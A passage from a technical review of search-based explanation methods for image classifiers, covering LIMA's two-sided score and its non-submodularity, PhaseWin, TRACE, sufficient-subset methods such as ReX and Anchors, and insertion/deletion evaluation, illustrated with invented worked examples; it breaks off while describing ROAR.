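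*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the score to LIMA, which Ruoyu Chen and others presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, and to Visual Precision Search, which extended the idea to object detectors in 2025. EAGLE (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images, by adding up the scores of the words in an answer. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes the LIMA score for a classifier with 1 in place of f(U), which shifts the scores of all sets equally and doesn't change their ranking. It also uses the score during training: if the top-ranked region lies outside the area that a person has marked as relevant, the network is penalized for relying on it.

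The two-sided scores for the invented classifiers are as follows.

| Regions in S | F, redundant example | F, joint example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| A, C | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| A, B, C | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Greedy search on F picks {A, B} in both examples. In the joint example, this is the best pair. In the redundant example, {A, C} has the higher value when shown alone, but hiding it leaves 0.6 because B is still visible, while hiding {A, B} leaves 0.2. {A, C} is therefore the better choice for finding a small picture that the classifier still recognises, and {A, B} is better for finding where the evidence for the daisy lies.

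In both examples F is additive, meaning that each region contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the set. The amounts are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 in the redundant example and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 in the joint one, exactly twice the Shapley values. This is no coincidence. Write z_i = 1 if region i is in S and 0 otherwise. A pair effect in f contributes z_i z_j when S is visible and (1 − z_i)(1 − z_j) when S is hidden, and the difference is

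z_i z_j − (1 − z_i)(1 − z_j) = z_i + z_j − 1,

which is additive. So if f contains only effects of single regions and of pairs, greedy search on F just ranks the regions by Shapley value, and a pair that duplicates evidence looks the same as a pair that has to work together.

The repair also fails when an object spans three regions. In a version of the joint example with a fifth region E, the 0.7 depends on A, B and E all being visible. Hiding any one of the three removes the 0.7, so A has a two-sided score of 0.7 and greedy search takes it first. Adding B then gains nothing, because the object is still incomplete when the set is visible and was already incomplete when the set is hidden. C gains 0.4, so the search takes C. With k = 3, the search ends with a set whose value is 0.2, although {A, B, E} has a value of 0.7 and the highest F. Ranking by Shapley value would have found {A, B, E},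 since A, B and E get 0.23 each and C gets 0.20.

Some versions of the score weight the visible part by α and the hidden part by 1 − α. In the original four-region examples, greedy search finds the best pair for both classifiers if α is between 0.67 and 0.71. This range is narrow and depends on the invented numbers, so it can't be used as a general rule for setting α.

### Why the two-sided score is not submodular

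Many of these papers describe their search as submodular optimisation, and the 2024 LIMA paper has "submodular subset selection" in its title. In *PhaseWin*, Gu and colleagues prove that the two-sided score is submodular only if it is additive.

The reason is a symmetry. For any set S,

F(S) + F(U ∖ S) = 2f(U),

because the terms f(S) and f(U ∖ S) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. It follows that a region u gains exactly as much when it joins S as when it joins all the regions outside S other than itself. In particular, u gains the same when it comes first as when it comes last. If F were submodular, the gain could only shrink or stay level as the set grew. A gain that never rises and ends where it started must be constant, and then F is additive.

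Gu and colleagues reach the same result by a slightly different argument. They start from an equivalent definition of submodularity, F(S) + F(T) ≥ F(S ∪ T) + F(S ∩ T), apply it to the complements of S and T, and use the symmetry to reverse the inequality. Both directions then hold, so the two sides are equal.

They add that an additive F leaves no interaction between regions. This is true of F but not of the underlying classifier, where A and B interact strongly in both four-region examples even though F is additive. Still, a real network surely has effects that involve three or more regions, so the conclusion holds in practice that F isn't submodular and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. The weaker guarantee based on γ doesn't help either. In the three-part object, adding B or E alone to A gains nothing, but adding both gains 0.7, so the γ of F is 0.

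The gains from a greedy search can reveal that a function isn't submodular. When greedy search maximises a monotone submodular function, its gains can never rise from one step to the next. The region chosen at each step was also available one step earlier, when it would have gained at least as much, and the search preferred another. A rise therefore rules out submodularity, but a function that isn't submodular can also produce falling gains. Gu and colleagues plot such curves for one photograph and two object detectors. The gains mostly shrank for Grounding DINO, with a few exceptions, and mostly grew for Florence-2. Anyone who has run a greedy search can make the same check without further computation, provided they plot the score that the search maximised.

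### Papers that still cite the guarantee

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, state without proof that their objectives are monotone and submodular, and cite the 1 − 1/e guarantee. Their objective for classifiers is a weighted sum of four terms adapted from the 2024 paper. One measures the network's confidence, one penalises regions that resemble each other, one rewards similarity to the explained class, and one, called collaboration, rewards regions that matter together.

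There are good reasons to doubt this claim, although the symmetry argument doesn't refute it, since that argument covers only the plain two-sided score. If f is submodular, a term that measures the drop from hiding S has the opposite property, with gains that grow as S grows, so a sum that contains such a term needs its own proof. The confidence term is also a problem because Gupta and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 within each batch of images, so the same set of regions can get a different score depending on what else is in the batch. Strictly speaking, such an objective isn't a function of the set. Computing it also requires gradients, so someone who can only query the classifier can't use it.

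Even people who know the result still use the old wording. A month after *PhaseWin*, its first author published *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which still describes greedy search as producing a "provably high-quality ordering".

None of this shows that greedy search works badly. Gu and colleagues suggest in *PhaseWin* that it does well because the usual insertion score rewards an early rise in probability, and greedy search takes the largest immediate gain at every step. This is plausible, but it explains success only on that score. No theorem currently bounds how far a greedy explanation of a neural network can be from the best one.

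### How PhaseWin saves evaluations

Greedy search recomputes every remaining region's gain after each choice, though most of those regions have no chance of being chosen next. If the score is submodular, a region's old gain is an upper limit on its new one, so the search can skip any region whose old gain is below the best recomputed gain without changing the result. The two-sided score gives no such limit. PhaseWin reuses old gains anyway, so it sometimes chooses differently from greedy search.

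PhaseWin works in phases. It starts each phase by computing the gain of every remaining region. It adds the region with the highest gain to the ranking, then compares the other regions' gains with two fixed fractions of that highest gain. It puts regions with gains above the higher fraction into a pool for immediate use, drops those below the lower one from the search, and keeps the rest for the next phase.

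Next, PhaseWin sorts the pool by the gains from the scan and moves the top ω regions into a window. Gu and colleagues set ω to 16 for images with 50 or 64 regions and to 32 for those with 100. PhaseWin recomputes only a few of the gains in the window. The simplest of its four policies rechecks just the highest-ranked region, and another rechecks the top two when they are close. If a fresh gain is too small compared with the reference, the phase ends and a new scan begins. Otherwise PhaseWin adds the region to the ranking or, in some cases, checks others first. After accepting a region, PhaseWin updates the reference and fills the gap in the window with the next region from the pool.

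In the redundant example, the scan finds two-sided gains of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for A, B, C and D. Suppose the higher fraction is one half, the lower fraction is one twentieth, and the phase ends when a fresh gain falls below half the reference. PhaseWin accepts A, puts B and C into the pool and discards D. It then rechecks B, whose gain is still 0.6, and C, whose gain is still 0.4. If it postpones neither, it has ranked three regions with six evaluations of F, compared with nine for greedy search.

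Old gains can be misleading, as in the three-part object. The scan gives A, B and E a gain of 0.7 each, but once PhaseWin accepts A, the true gains of B and E drop to zero. PhaseWin detects the drop when it rechecks the gains, but the stored order of the pool is now wrong. Gu and colleagues find that PhaseWin does much worse than greedy search on about 13% of their classification images, and they attribute the worst cases to evidence scattered over many small regions. Dividing the picture more coarsely brought the two methods close together on the three images with the largest gaps, but this doesn't establish how often coarser division helps, because those images were selected for their failures.

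### The assumptions behind PhaseWin's guarantee

The theory of PhaseWin assumes that the regions fall into q blocks, such as the parts of an object, and that F depends mainly on which blocks the set has a region from. Adding regions from new blocks brings diminishing returns. Adding another region from a block already in use increases F only slightly, and by less than a region from any new block would.

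Under this assumption, the best region in each scan always opens a new block, so there are at most q + 1 phases. With a fixed window, the work in each phase grows linearly with the number of regions d. If q does not change when the user divides the picture more finely, the total work also grows linearly with d, while the work of greedy search grows with d². The value of F for the first k regions in the ranking also comes close to 63% of the best F, minus the remainders, as long as PhaseWin nearly always picks the best region available and rarely discards any.

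Because F is symmetric, this assumption can hold only if every block consists of a single region. Suppose u and v are in the same block. Under the assumption, u should gain a lot if it comes first in the set, but only a little if it comes last, because v has already opened the block. Under F, however, a region gains the same amount in either position. With single-region blocks, q equals d, and the limit on the number of evaluations grows with d² again.

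The redundant example shows the conflict. A and B carry the same evidence and would form a natural block, yet F rises by another 0.6 when the second of them is added. Without D, the one-sided value f fits the assumption in this example, with A and B as a block worth 0.6 and C as a block worth 0.2. The theory could therefore support a version of PhaseWin that searches f. Gu and colleagues observe near-linear growth in experiments with the two-sided score that PhaseWin uses, but no proof supports it.

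Two further conditions apply. At least one region from every untouched block must still be available, which PhaseWin is designed to ensure by discarding very little. F must also rise and fall roughly in step with f, because otherwise a high F is no evidence of a high f. Gu and colleagues give an example with regions in a row, where f(S) counts the neighbouring pairs with one member inside S and one outside. A set and its complement have the same count, and the full row has a count of zero, so F is 0 for every set. F therefore can't guide a search, although f ranges from 0 to d − 1. No image classifier behaves like this, but the example shows that the second condition can't be taken for granted.

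### Best sets that no ranking contains

Greedy search and PhaseWin both rank the regions, and an explanation of size k is the first k regions in the ranking. In the joint example, the best single region is C and the best pair is {A, B}. A ranking that starts with C cannot have A and B as its first two regions, so any method that only extends its earlier choices must miss either the best single region or the best pair.

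Testing every pair is feasible with 30 regions, which form only 435 pairs. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* proposes CoPAIR, which makes searching for pairs practical with finer divisions. CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into coarse groups, tests each group alone, and then tests all pairs among the best groups. It splits the best pair of groups back into regions, ranks those regions by greedy search, and keeps just enough of them to reach 80% of the pair's score. Greedy search or PhaseWin then adds further regions. CoPAIR would find A and B if they fell into one group. If they fell into separate groups, each would score zero alone, and a small shortlist could drop them before the pair test.

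TRACE, from the same paper, searches over whole sets of exactly k regions instead of building a set one region at a time. It assigns each region a number that controls how often the region appears in randomly drawn sets, and all the numbers start out equal. In each round, TRACE draws a batch of sets, runs the classifier on them and selects the best-scoring fraction. It then raises the numbers of regions that are common in the selected sets and lowers the others. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best set it has tested. In the joint example there are six possible pairs, so ten random draws have about an 84% chance of including {A, B}.

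To find a larger set, TRACE relies on sets that contain part of it and already score a little higher. Random draws alone are too unlikely to find it, since a draw of five out of 30 regions hits one particular set once in 142,506 tries on average. If the classifier responds to three or four regions of an object, TRACE can follow that signal, but greedy search may miss it because it starts from single regions. If the classifier responds only to all five, neither method has a signal to follow. The user also has to choose k in advance, and repeated runs can return different sets.

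The results give a rough idea of how much greedy search loses by looking only one step ahead. Gu and colleagues let greedy search continue from TRACE's set, on correctly classified images with 64 regions. For CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions, the average insertion score rose from 0.843 to 0.868. For ResNet-101, it rose only from 0.841 to 0.848, while the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. TRACE scored its sets by f(S) alone in these tests, so one would expect a better result for visible regions at the expense of hidden ones. On ResNet-101, at least, TRACE found little that greedy search had missed, though TRACE may also have missed better sets, since nobody computed the true optimum.

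## Finding the smallest set that keeps the prediction

The user can look for the smallest set of regions that keeps the probability at or above t, or keeps the class in first place, instead of fixing the budget k. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues prove in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) that computing such sets exactly is intractable, so no practical method can fully guarantee that it finds the smallest one.

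### Smallest sets and irreducible sets

A sufficient set is irreducible if it contains no smaller sufficient set. Every region in it is needed, but a different sufficient set elsewhere in the picture may have fewer regions. Most papers call irreducible sets "minimal", which is easy to confuse with "smallest".

The two invented classifiers have few enough regions that the table can list every irreducible set. The last column shows which regions the user would have to hide to push f below t, again with no unnecessary regions.

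| Classifier | t | Irreducible sufficient sets | Sets to hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant | 0.6 | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| Redundant | 0.8 | {A, C}, {B, C} | {C}, {A, B} |
| Joint | 0.2 | {C}, {A, B} | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Joint | 0.6 | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |

In the redundant example, {A} and {B} are equally good answers at a threshold of 0.6, as are {A, C} and {B, C} at 0.8. In the joint example at a threshold of 0.2, {A, B} is irreducible, even though {C} also meets the threshold and is half the size.

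The last column is contrastive because it shows what would have to be missing for the prediction to fail. If f is monotone, hiding a set of regions loses the prediction exactly when the set shares a region with every irreducible sufficient set. The redundant classifier keeps its prediction without A because B is still there, but a user who has seen only {A} would expect it to fail.

Real classifiers aren't monotone, so irreducibility is hard to check. Three regions might reach t together, and one of them might reach it alone, even though every pair falls short. A program that only tries dropping one region at a time would stop at three.

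### Removing regions from the full picture

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, work backwards from the full picture to find what they call sufficient input subsets. The method has four steps:

1. Hide each visible region in turn and run the classifier on each result.
2. Hide for good the region whose absence lowers f the least. Repeat until the picture is blank, and record the order.
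3. Restore the regions in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until f reaches t. The restored regions are a sufficient set.
4. Hide that set and start again with the remaining regions. Stop when they no longer reach t together.

In the redundant example, suppose the search breaks ties by hiding A first, then hides D, C and B, in that order. At a threshold of 0.6, restoring B is enough, so the search reports {B}. Without B, the remaining regions still score 0.8, and another round finds {A}. At a threshold of 0.8, the search reports {B, C} and stops, because the remaining regions, A and D, together score only 0.6. It never reports {A, C}, because its sets can't share regions.

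Backward selection also works on the joint example, where greedy search fails. It removes D and C first, since hiding A or B would lower the score by 0.7, and is left with {A, B}. However, it still returns {A, B} at a threshold of 0.2 and finds the smaller set {C} only in the next round.

Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single region from a reported set takes f below t. Otherwise, step 2 would have found a smaller set that still reached t, and step 3 would have stopped there. They also prove that hiding all the reported sets together takes f below t. Neither result shows that any set is the smallest possible, and when f isn't monotone, a set that passes the single-region test can still contain a smaller subset that reaches t.

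With 30 regions, each round takes 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 forward passes. The paper applies the method to single pixels, which would take about 4 billion passes per round for an Inception V3 input. Its image experiment therefore used small handwritten digits, with t = 0.7. A set of pixels that was sufficient for one network was typically not sufficient for a second, even though the two had similar accuracy. The convolutional network relied mostly on short connected strokes, while the simpler network without convolutions relied on pixels spread over the whole digit.

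### How many separate sets one image has

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for several sufficient sets per image. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of square patches and required a set to keep at least 90% of the full image's probability. Their beam search starts with the w patches that a heat map from another method ranks highest. In each round, it tries adding each of 15 highly ranked patches to every current set, runs the classifier on all the results and keeps the best w. With w = 4, the search would solve the joint example, because it would keep A alongside C and try {A, B} in the next round.

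With w = 15, each round takes up to 225 forward passes, so reaching a set of ten patches takes about 2,000. Shitole and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per image. Running the classifier on each set confirms that it is sufficient, but the search may have missed a smaller one.

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the search found a set of at most ten patches, about a fifth of the picture, for 80% of the images. The classifier was VGGNet, an older convolutional network. Taking patches in the order of a heat map from Grad-CAM or I-GOS, two gradient-based methods, produced such a set for only about 50%.

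The paper's counts of separate sets, meaning sets with no patch in common, contradict each other. In one table, the average is 1.87 per image and the most common number is two. In another table for the same search, 79% of images have one set, 15% have two and 3% have three or four, which implies an average of about 1.2. Depending on which table is right, either about a fifth or more than half of images have several separate sets. Both figures could be too low, since the search doesn't find every set.

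The number of sufficient sets also depends on the image. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a starfish with four different sets of regions, each sufficient for the label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports no images with multiple explanations in its medical datasets. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) introduces MultEX, a tool built to find several sufficient sets, and reports that it finds more of them than earlier tools.

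Shitole and colleagues present the sets in a structured attention graph. At the top are up to three sufficient sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set are copies with one patch removed, then two, each labelled with the classifier's probability. One graph explains why VGGNet labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A fence and its reflection together scored more than 83%, but the fence alone scored 52%, so the network was also using the reflection as evidence for a cart.

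In a study with 60 students, each participant saw ten pairs of partly covered images and guessed which of the two would score higher. Those with the graph got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM, barely better than the 5 expected from guessing. The task suited the graph because it already shows the probabilities of similar copies, and participants could click on an option to highlight the related ones. Students who saw only the sufficient sets, without the graph below them, did significantly worse. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also notes that the task used images with multiple explanations, so the result may not apply to images with just one.

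### Splitting the picture only where it matters

ReX, the tool by Chockler and colleagues, cuts the image at random into four rectangles, so it doesn't need a segmentation program. It runs the classifier on every combination of the rectangles and gives each one a responsibility of 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest irreducible sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if there is no such set. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives the example of a label that needs at least five parts, each of which gets 1/5.

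Responsibility distinguishes the two invented classifiers, while LIME's weights barely do. At a threshold of 0.6, A and B each have a responsibility of 1 in the redundant example and 1/2 in the joint one.

Next, ReX takes the smallest combination that keeps the label and cuts its rectangles into four again. If keeping the label takes two rectangles, ReX leaves one intact while it divides the other. It stops when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility. By default, ReX repeats the whole procedure from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results, so that they don't depend on a single cut. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in order of average responsibility until the original label is again the classifier's top prediction.

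The number of forward passes grows at most linearly with the number of pixels. In practice it can be much lower, because ReX skips most of the picture after the first cut. If a single rectangle of average size were enough each time, a 224-by-224-pixel image would need seven rounds of about 15 passes. With 20 starting cuts, the ranking would take roughly 2,100 passes.

The final set is sufficient, since the classifier makes the same prediction from it alone, but it may not be irreducible. A pixel added early can become unnecessary once later ones are added, and ReX doesn't check for this. Backward selection ensures that no single pixel can be removed without changing the prediction, but it needs far more forward passes.

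Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by adding pixels in each method's ranked order until the classifier gave its original label again. The table shows the average share of the image that had to be added, measured on a collection of ImageNet photographs.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 (transformer) | ConvNeXt-Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
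| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including this last step. Its sets are the smallest for all three networks, but the test favors ReX because LIME can't rank the pixels within a region. All the tools ran with their default settings, which may partly explain KernelSHAP's poor result. The 3.3% isn't comparable with the 20% from Shitole and colleagues, because they required 90% of the original probability and ReX only requires the label to rank first.

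When ReX tests a set, it fills the masked pixels in only one way, usually with zeros. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to find sufficient pixel sets, acknowledges that almost every masked copy is unlike the images the network was trained on. The 2026 medical paper also computes what ReX calls complete explanations, which are generally larger than the sufficient ones and contain more information.

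### Letting the rest of the picture vary

A set that is sufficient on a grey background may not be sufficient on another background. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore tests a set S by keeping its regions and covering the others with parts of another image. The precision of S is the probability that such a composite keeps the original label. S is an anchor if the method establishes with 95% confidence that its precision is at least 0.95.

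The search keeps up to ten candidate sets and extends them one region at a time, like the beam search above. But it can't measure a candidate's precision with a single forward pass, so it must choose how many composites to test for each one. It repeatedly tests the candidate with the best average so far and the other candidate that could still be better, and stops when the gap between them is small enough. This uses few passes on weak candidates. Among the anchors it finds, it chooses the one that applies to the largest share of random composites, usually the one with the fewest regions.

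Confirming even a perfect anchor takes at least 59 composites, since 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. If the true precision is 0.96, confirming that it exceeds 0.95 takes a few thousand composites. Ribeiro and colleagues report running times from a few seconds to a few minutes. When the predicted label scores only slightly higher than another label, almost any change to the image can change the prediction, and the anchor may have to include nearly every region.

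"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" gives only one example from image classification, a beagle recognised by Inception V3. The anchor consisted of several parts of the dog, and the network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when these were pasted into images that put the dog underwater, in the sky or on a human body. The paper's measured results come from other tasks. In a study with 26 users, those who saw one anchor predicted a visual question answering system's replies with 93% and 99% precision on two images, compared with 58% and 76% for those who saw LIME explanations. Those anchors were words in the question, so the study doesn't show that anchors made of image regions help people.

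The 95% also depends on which images the method pastes in. Ribeiro and colleagues call their composites quite unrealistic, and high precision on them doesn't guarantee that the classifier would give the same label to real photographs containing the same parts.

### Proving that a set is sufficient

A verifier is a program that can prove the label stays the same, instead of relying on a sample. It analyses the network's calculations, so it needs access to the parameters. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a set S as sufficient if the label stays the same for every image that matches the original on S and differs elsewhere by no more than a chosen distance ε. To shrink the set, the method frees one pixel at a time, uses the verifier to check whether the label is still certain, and fixes the pixel again if it isn't.

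Fixing more pixels leaves fewer images to check, so every set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. Testing one pixel at a time is therefore enough to guarantee that no smaller set within the final set is sufficient. The final set still may not be the smallest sufficient set overall, because the result depends on the order in which the method frees the pixels.

The meaning of such a set depends heavily on ε. If no change of size ε anywhere in the image can alter the label, the empty set is sufficient and explains nothing. If ε allows any pixel value, the rest of the picture could show a different animal, and hardly any small set would be sufficient. Sets are usually verified only against small changes, so they don't show what the classifier would do if the other regions were missing.

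The main obstacle is the size of the network. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once, using bounds on the network's output that take little compute, so it doesn't have to choose an order for freeing them. It also estimates how far the result is from a truly irreducible set. The paper claims to be the first to scale to large networks while also producing smaller explanations, and reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, an earlier tool, on "medium- to large-scale" networks. The abstract doesn't define "large", so the claim alone doesn't establish that a proof is feasible for Inception V3, with its 25 million parameters, let alone for the models of 2026.

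### Confident labels on meaningless pixels

As a sufficient set gets smaller, people may no longer recognize the object in it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. On average, less than 5% of the pixels were enough for the classifier to give its prediction a probability of 99%. A ResNet20 that classified 92.5% of the full images correctly was equally accurate when each image was reduced to the 5% of pixels selected for it. Four people who tried to classify such reduced images got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for whole images.

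The ImageNet experiments used a faster version of the method that needs gradients. Inception V3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90%, and these pixels were often near the border. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table.

Carter and colleagues blame the classifier and its training data. The pixels are unaltered and the network does assign these probabilities, so a faithful explanation has to reflect them. To show that the patterns are real, they trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels in each training image. Given only the selected 5% of pixels in new images, these networks reached 92.5% accuracy, while networks trained on random pixels reached about 50%. The researchers conclude that the benchmark contains signals that predict the class but that people can't see.

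The retraining test is weaker than it seems, because the pixels were selected to support the original network's predicted label. The positions of the remaining pixels can therefore reveal that label, even if their colours say little about the object. A new network could learn to predict the label from these positions, which may be why it matched the original network's accuracy. Random pixels don't control for this, because their positions don't depend on the label. Consistent with this explanation, a ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same full images from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns can predict the class, which is also possible.

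The classifier should not be 99% confident about a scatter of dots, but that doesn't mean it relied on those dots to classify the whole photograph. Backward selection tries a huge number of pixel combinations and keeps those the network classifies with high confidence, and a network can respond oddly to images unlike any it was trained on. The set correctly shows which pixels are enough for the prediction on a blank background, and is misleading only if someone reads it as the reason for the original prediction.

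Such accidents are much less likely with whole regions because there are far fewer subsets to choose from. Thirty regions have about a billion subsets, while the 1,024 pixels of even a small CIFAR-10 image have more than 10³⁰⁰. A user who finds a strange sufficient set can also test it with several fills or on other backgrounds, as Anchors does. If the classifier keeps the label only with a grey fill, the set's sufficiency probably depends on that fill. The evidence against the classifier is much stronger if the plate and table still produce "pizza" on many backgrounds.

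## Testing whether the chosen regions drive the prediction

A user can check a set S of regions with two more forward passes. One shows only S and gives f(S), and the other hides S and gives f(U ∖ S), where U is the set of all regions. In the redundant example, {A, C} does better on the first test and {A, B} on the second. These tests identify sets that neither keep the prediction when shown nor lower it when hidden. They don't determine whether another set would do better or how much of the change comes from the fill. Most published comparisons use broader tests, which measure different things.

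### How well the surrogate fits

Surrogate fit, the R² of the linear model on masked copies, applies only to methods that give every region a weight. Its formula is

R² = 1 − Σ_i π_i · (f(S_i) − g(z_i))² / Σ_i π_i · (f(S_i) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the weighted average of the classifier's outputs and π_i is the copy's closeness to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user an estimate of this kind along with the explanation. Fresh masked copies make the test fairer than the ones used for fitting.

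R² can be low because an explanation's weights are poorly chosen or because no choice of weights would predict well. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) distinguishes these cases by turning each explanation into a predictor, testing it on held-out data, and comparing its R² with the best an additive model can achieve.

In the redundant example, LIME's weights reach an R² of 0.71 over the 16 masks, the highest any linear model can reach. The weights from single removals (0.20 for C and zero for the rest) reach only 0.13, even with the best intercept. But on the five pictures with at most one region missing, the single-removal weights are exactly right, and LIME's are wrong about A and B. An R² therefore means little unless the paper states which masked copies it used. This test does not apply to methods such as STREAK, which return only a set of regions and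 no surrogate model.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Let S_m be the first m regions in a ranking of d regions. The two scores are

Insertion = (1/d) · Σ_{m=1}^{d} f(S_m),

Deletion = (1/d) · Σ_{m=1}^{d} f(U ∖ S_m).

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion metrics for rankings of pixels and described them as areas under a probability curve. In practice, programs remove or add pixels in batches. Agarwal and Nguyen removed 1,792 pixels at a time, which takes 28 steps for a 224-by-224-pixel image.

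Here are two rankings of the regions in the redundant example.

| Regions added or removed | Insertion, order A, C, B, D | Insertion, order A, B, C, D | Deletion, order A, C, B, D | Deletion, order A, B, C, D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The order with C second scores better on insertion, because B adds nothing once A is visible. The order with B second scores better on deletion, because B still supports the daisy prediction when A is hidden. Both orders do better than a random one, which averages 0.625 on insertion and 0.425 on deletion.

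In the joint example, the results are reversed. The order A, B, C, D scores 0.625 on insertion and A, C, B, D only 0.50, because the object contributes to the prediction only when both halves are visible. On deletion, A, C, B, D is better, at 0.05 against 0.10, because removing A already destroys the object and leaves C as the only evidence. The two tests can therefore disagree without either having failed, since several regions may carry the same evidence or work only together.

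The two tests can also disagree on real networks. *AgroVisNet* (2026) presents a network that recognises crop diseases from photographs of leaves, and tests heat maps from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 images. The maps beat a random order on insertion but lost on deletion, where lower is better, with scores of 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225 for the random order. The paper explains that the leaf fills most of the frame, so plenty of diseased tissue remains after the highlighted part is removed. That is reasonable, but random removal also scatters holes over the whole leaf, which may ruin the texture faster than one compact hole of the same size. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM won both tests, with 0.081 against 0.211 on deletion and 0.888 against 0.605 on insertion.

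Some methods fail to beat the random baseline, so it is worth computing every time. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a grey patch over photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes, and measured the importance of each spot by the drop in probability when it was covered. The resulting maps scored 0.256 on deletion, worse than the 0.215 scored by random maps.

Researchers disagree about which score to trust more. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the original photograph, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank picture. Both curves run through every stage between full and blank, but the starting point matters for good explanations, because their deletion curve drops early, while most of the image is still there, and their insertion curve rises early, while most of it is missing. The paper also reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more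 spread-out maps do better on insertion. Its own method does best on deletion. *AgroVisNet*, whose maps fail the deletion test, calls insertion more informative. A test chosen after seeing the results is much weaker evidence, so any comparison should report both scores.

Averaging over all steps can also hide what happens in the few steps that remove the evidence. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports that in very large images, the evidence may cover less than 0.01% of the picture. Nearly every step of an ordinary deletion curve then comes after the evidence is gone, so the paper also uses a logarithmic scale, which devotes more of the curve to the first few pixels.

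### The fill and the circularity objection

The deletion and insertion scores both depend on the fill. Blur leaves so much evidence that the deletion curve often can't get near zero and the insertion curve starts well above zero. There is no standard fill, and insertion scores from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* starts insertion from a blurred image, while *Making Sense of Dependence* starts from a black one.

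A subtler problem arises when the method and the test use the same fill. If LIME and the deletion test both paint regions grey, LIME gets credit for predicting how grey patches affect the network's output, including when they cause the label "jigsaw puzzle".

The usual response is to repeat the test with other fills. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, the mean colour and blur. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one unusual fill, but separate scores are more useful because they show whether one method scores better with black and another with blur.

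The objection about circularity goes further. Many recent methods search for the ranking that scores best on insertion and deletion, and their papers then grade them on insertion and deletion. For the two-sided score F from the section on direct search, the overlap is exact:

(1/d) · Σ_{m=1}^{d} F(S_m) = Insertion − Deletion + f(U).

The last term is the same for every ranking, so a search that maximises F at every step also maximises, one term at a time, the difference between the two scores its authors use to compare it with LIME. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the areas under the two curves and reports the difference between them as its measure of faithfulness. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that search-based methods optimise quantities aligned with faithfulness and count this as a strength.

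If a user wants the five regions that best preserve the prediction, a method that finds a higher f(S) is better. But the circularity matters when someone takes the score as evidence of something else, such as that the network used those regions when it classified the whole photograph. A search can find regions that score well because the network reacts oddly to the fill, as backward selection on single pixels may have done.

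*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve and then examines the network's internal features. The insertion score can stay high even after the features that supported the original prediction are lost, which means that the kept pixels produce the right label through different internal features. Insertion can't detect this change because its score depends only on the network's output.

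A method that chooses regions by optimising a score needs at least one test that was not part of its objective. The easiest test is to replace the removed regions with a type of fill that the method did not use during optimisation. A more convincing test is to apply the method to a classifier whose evidence is known in advance and check whether it finds that evidence.

### Retraining the classifier, or correcting the fill

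The unfamiliar look of masked copies distorts these tests too. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and others introduced in 2019, deals with this by training a new network on pictures with holes. It works as follows:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Cover the same share of top-ranked pixels in each of them.
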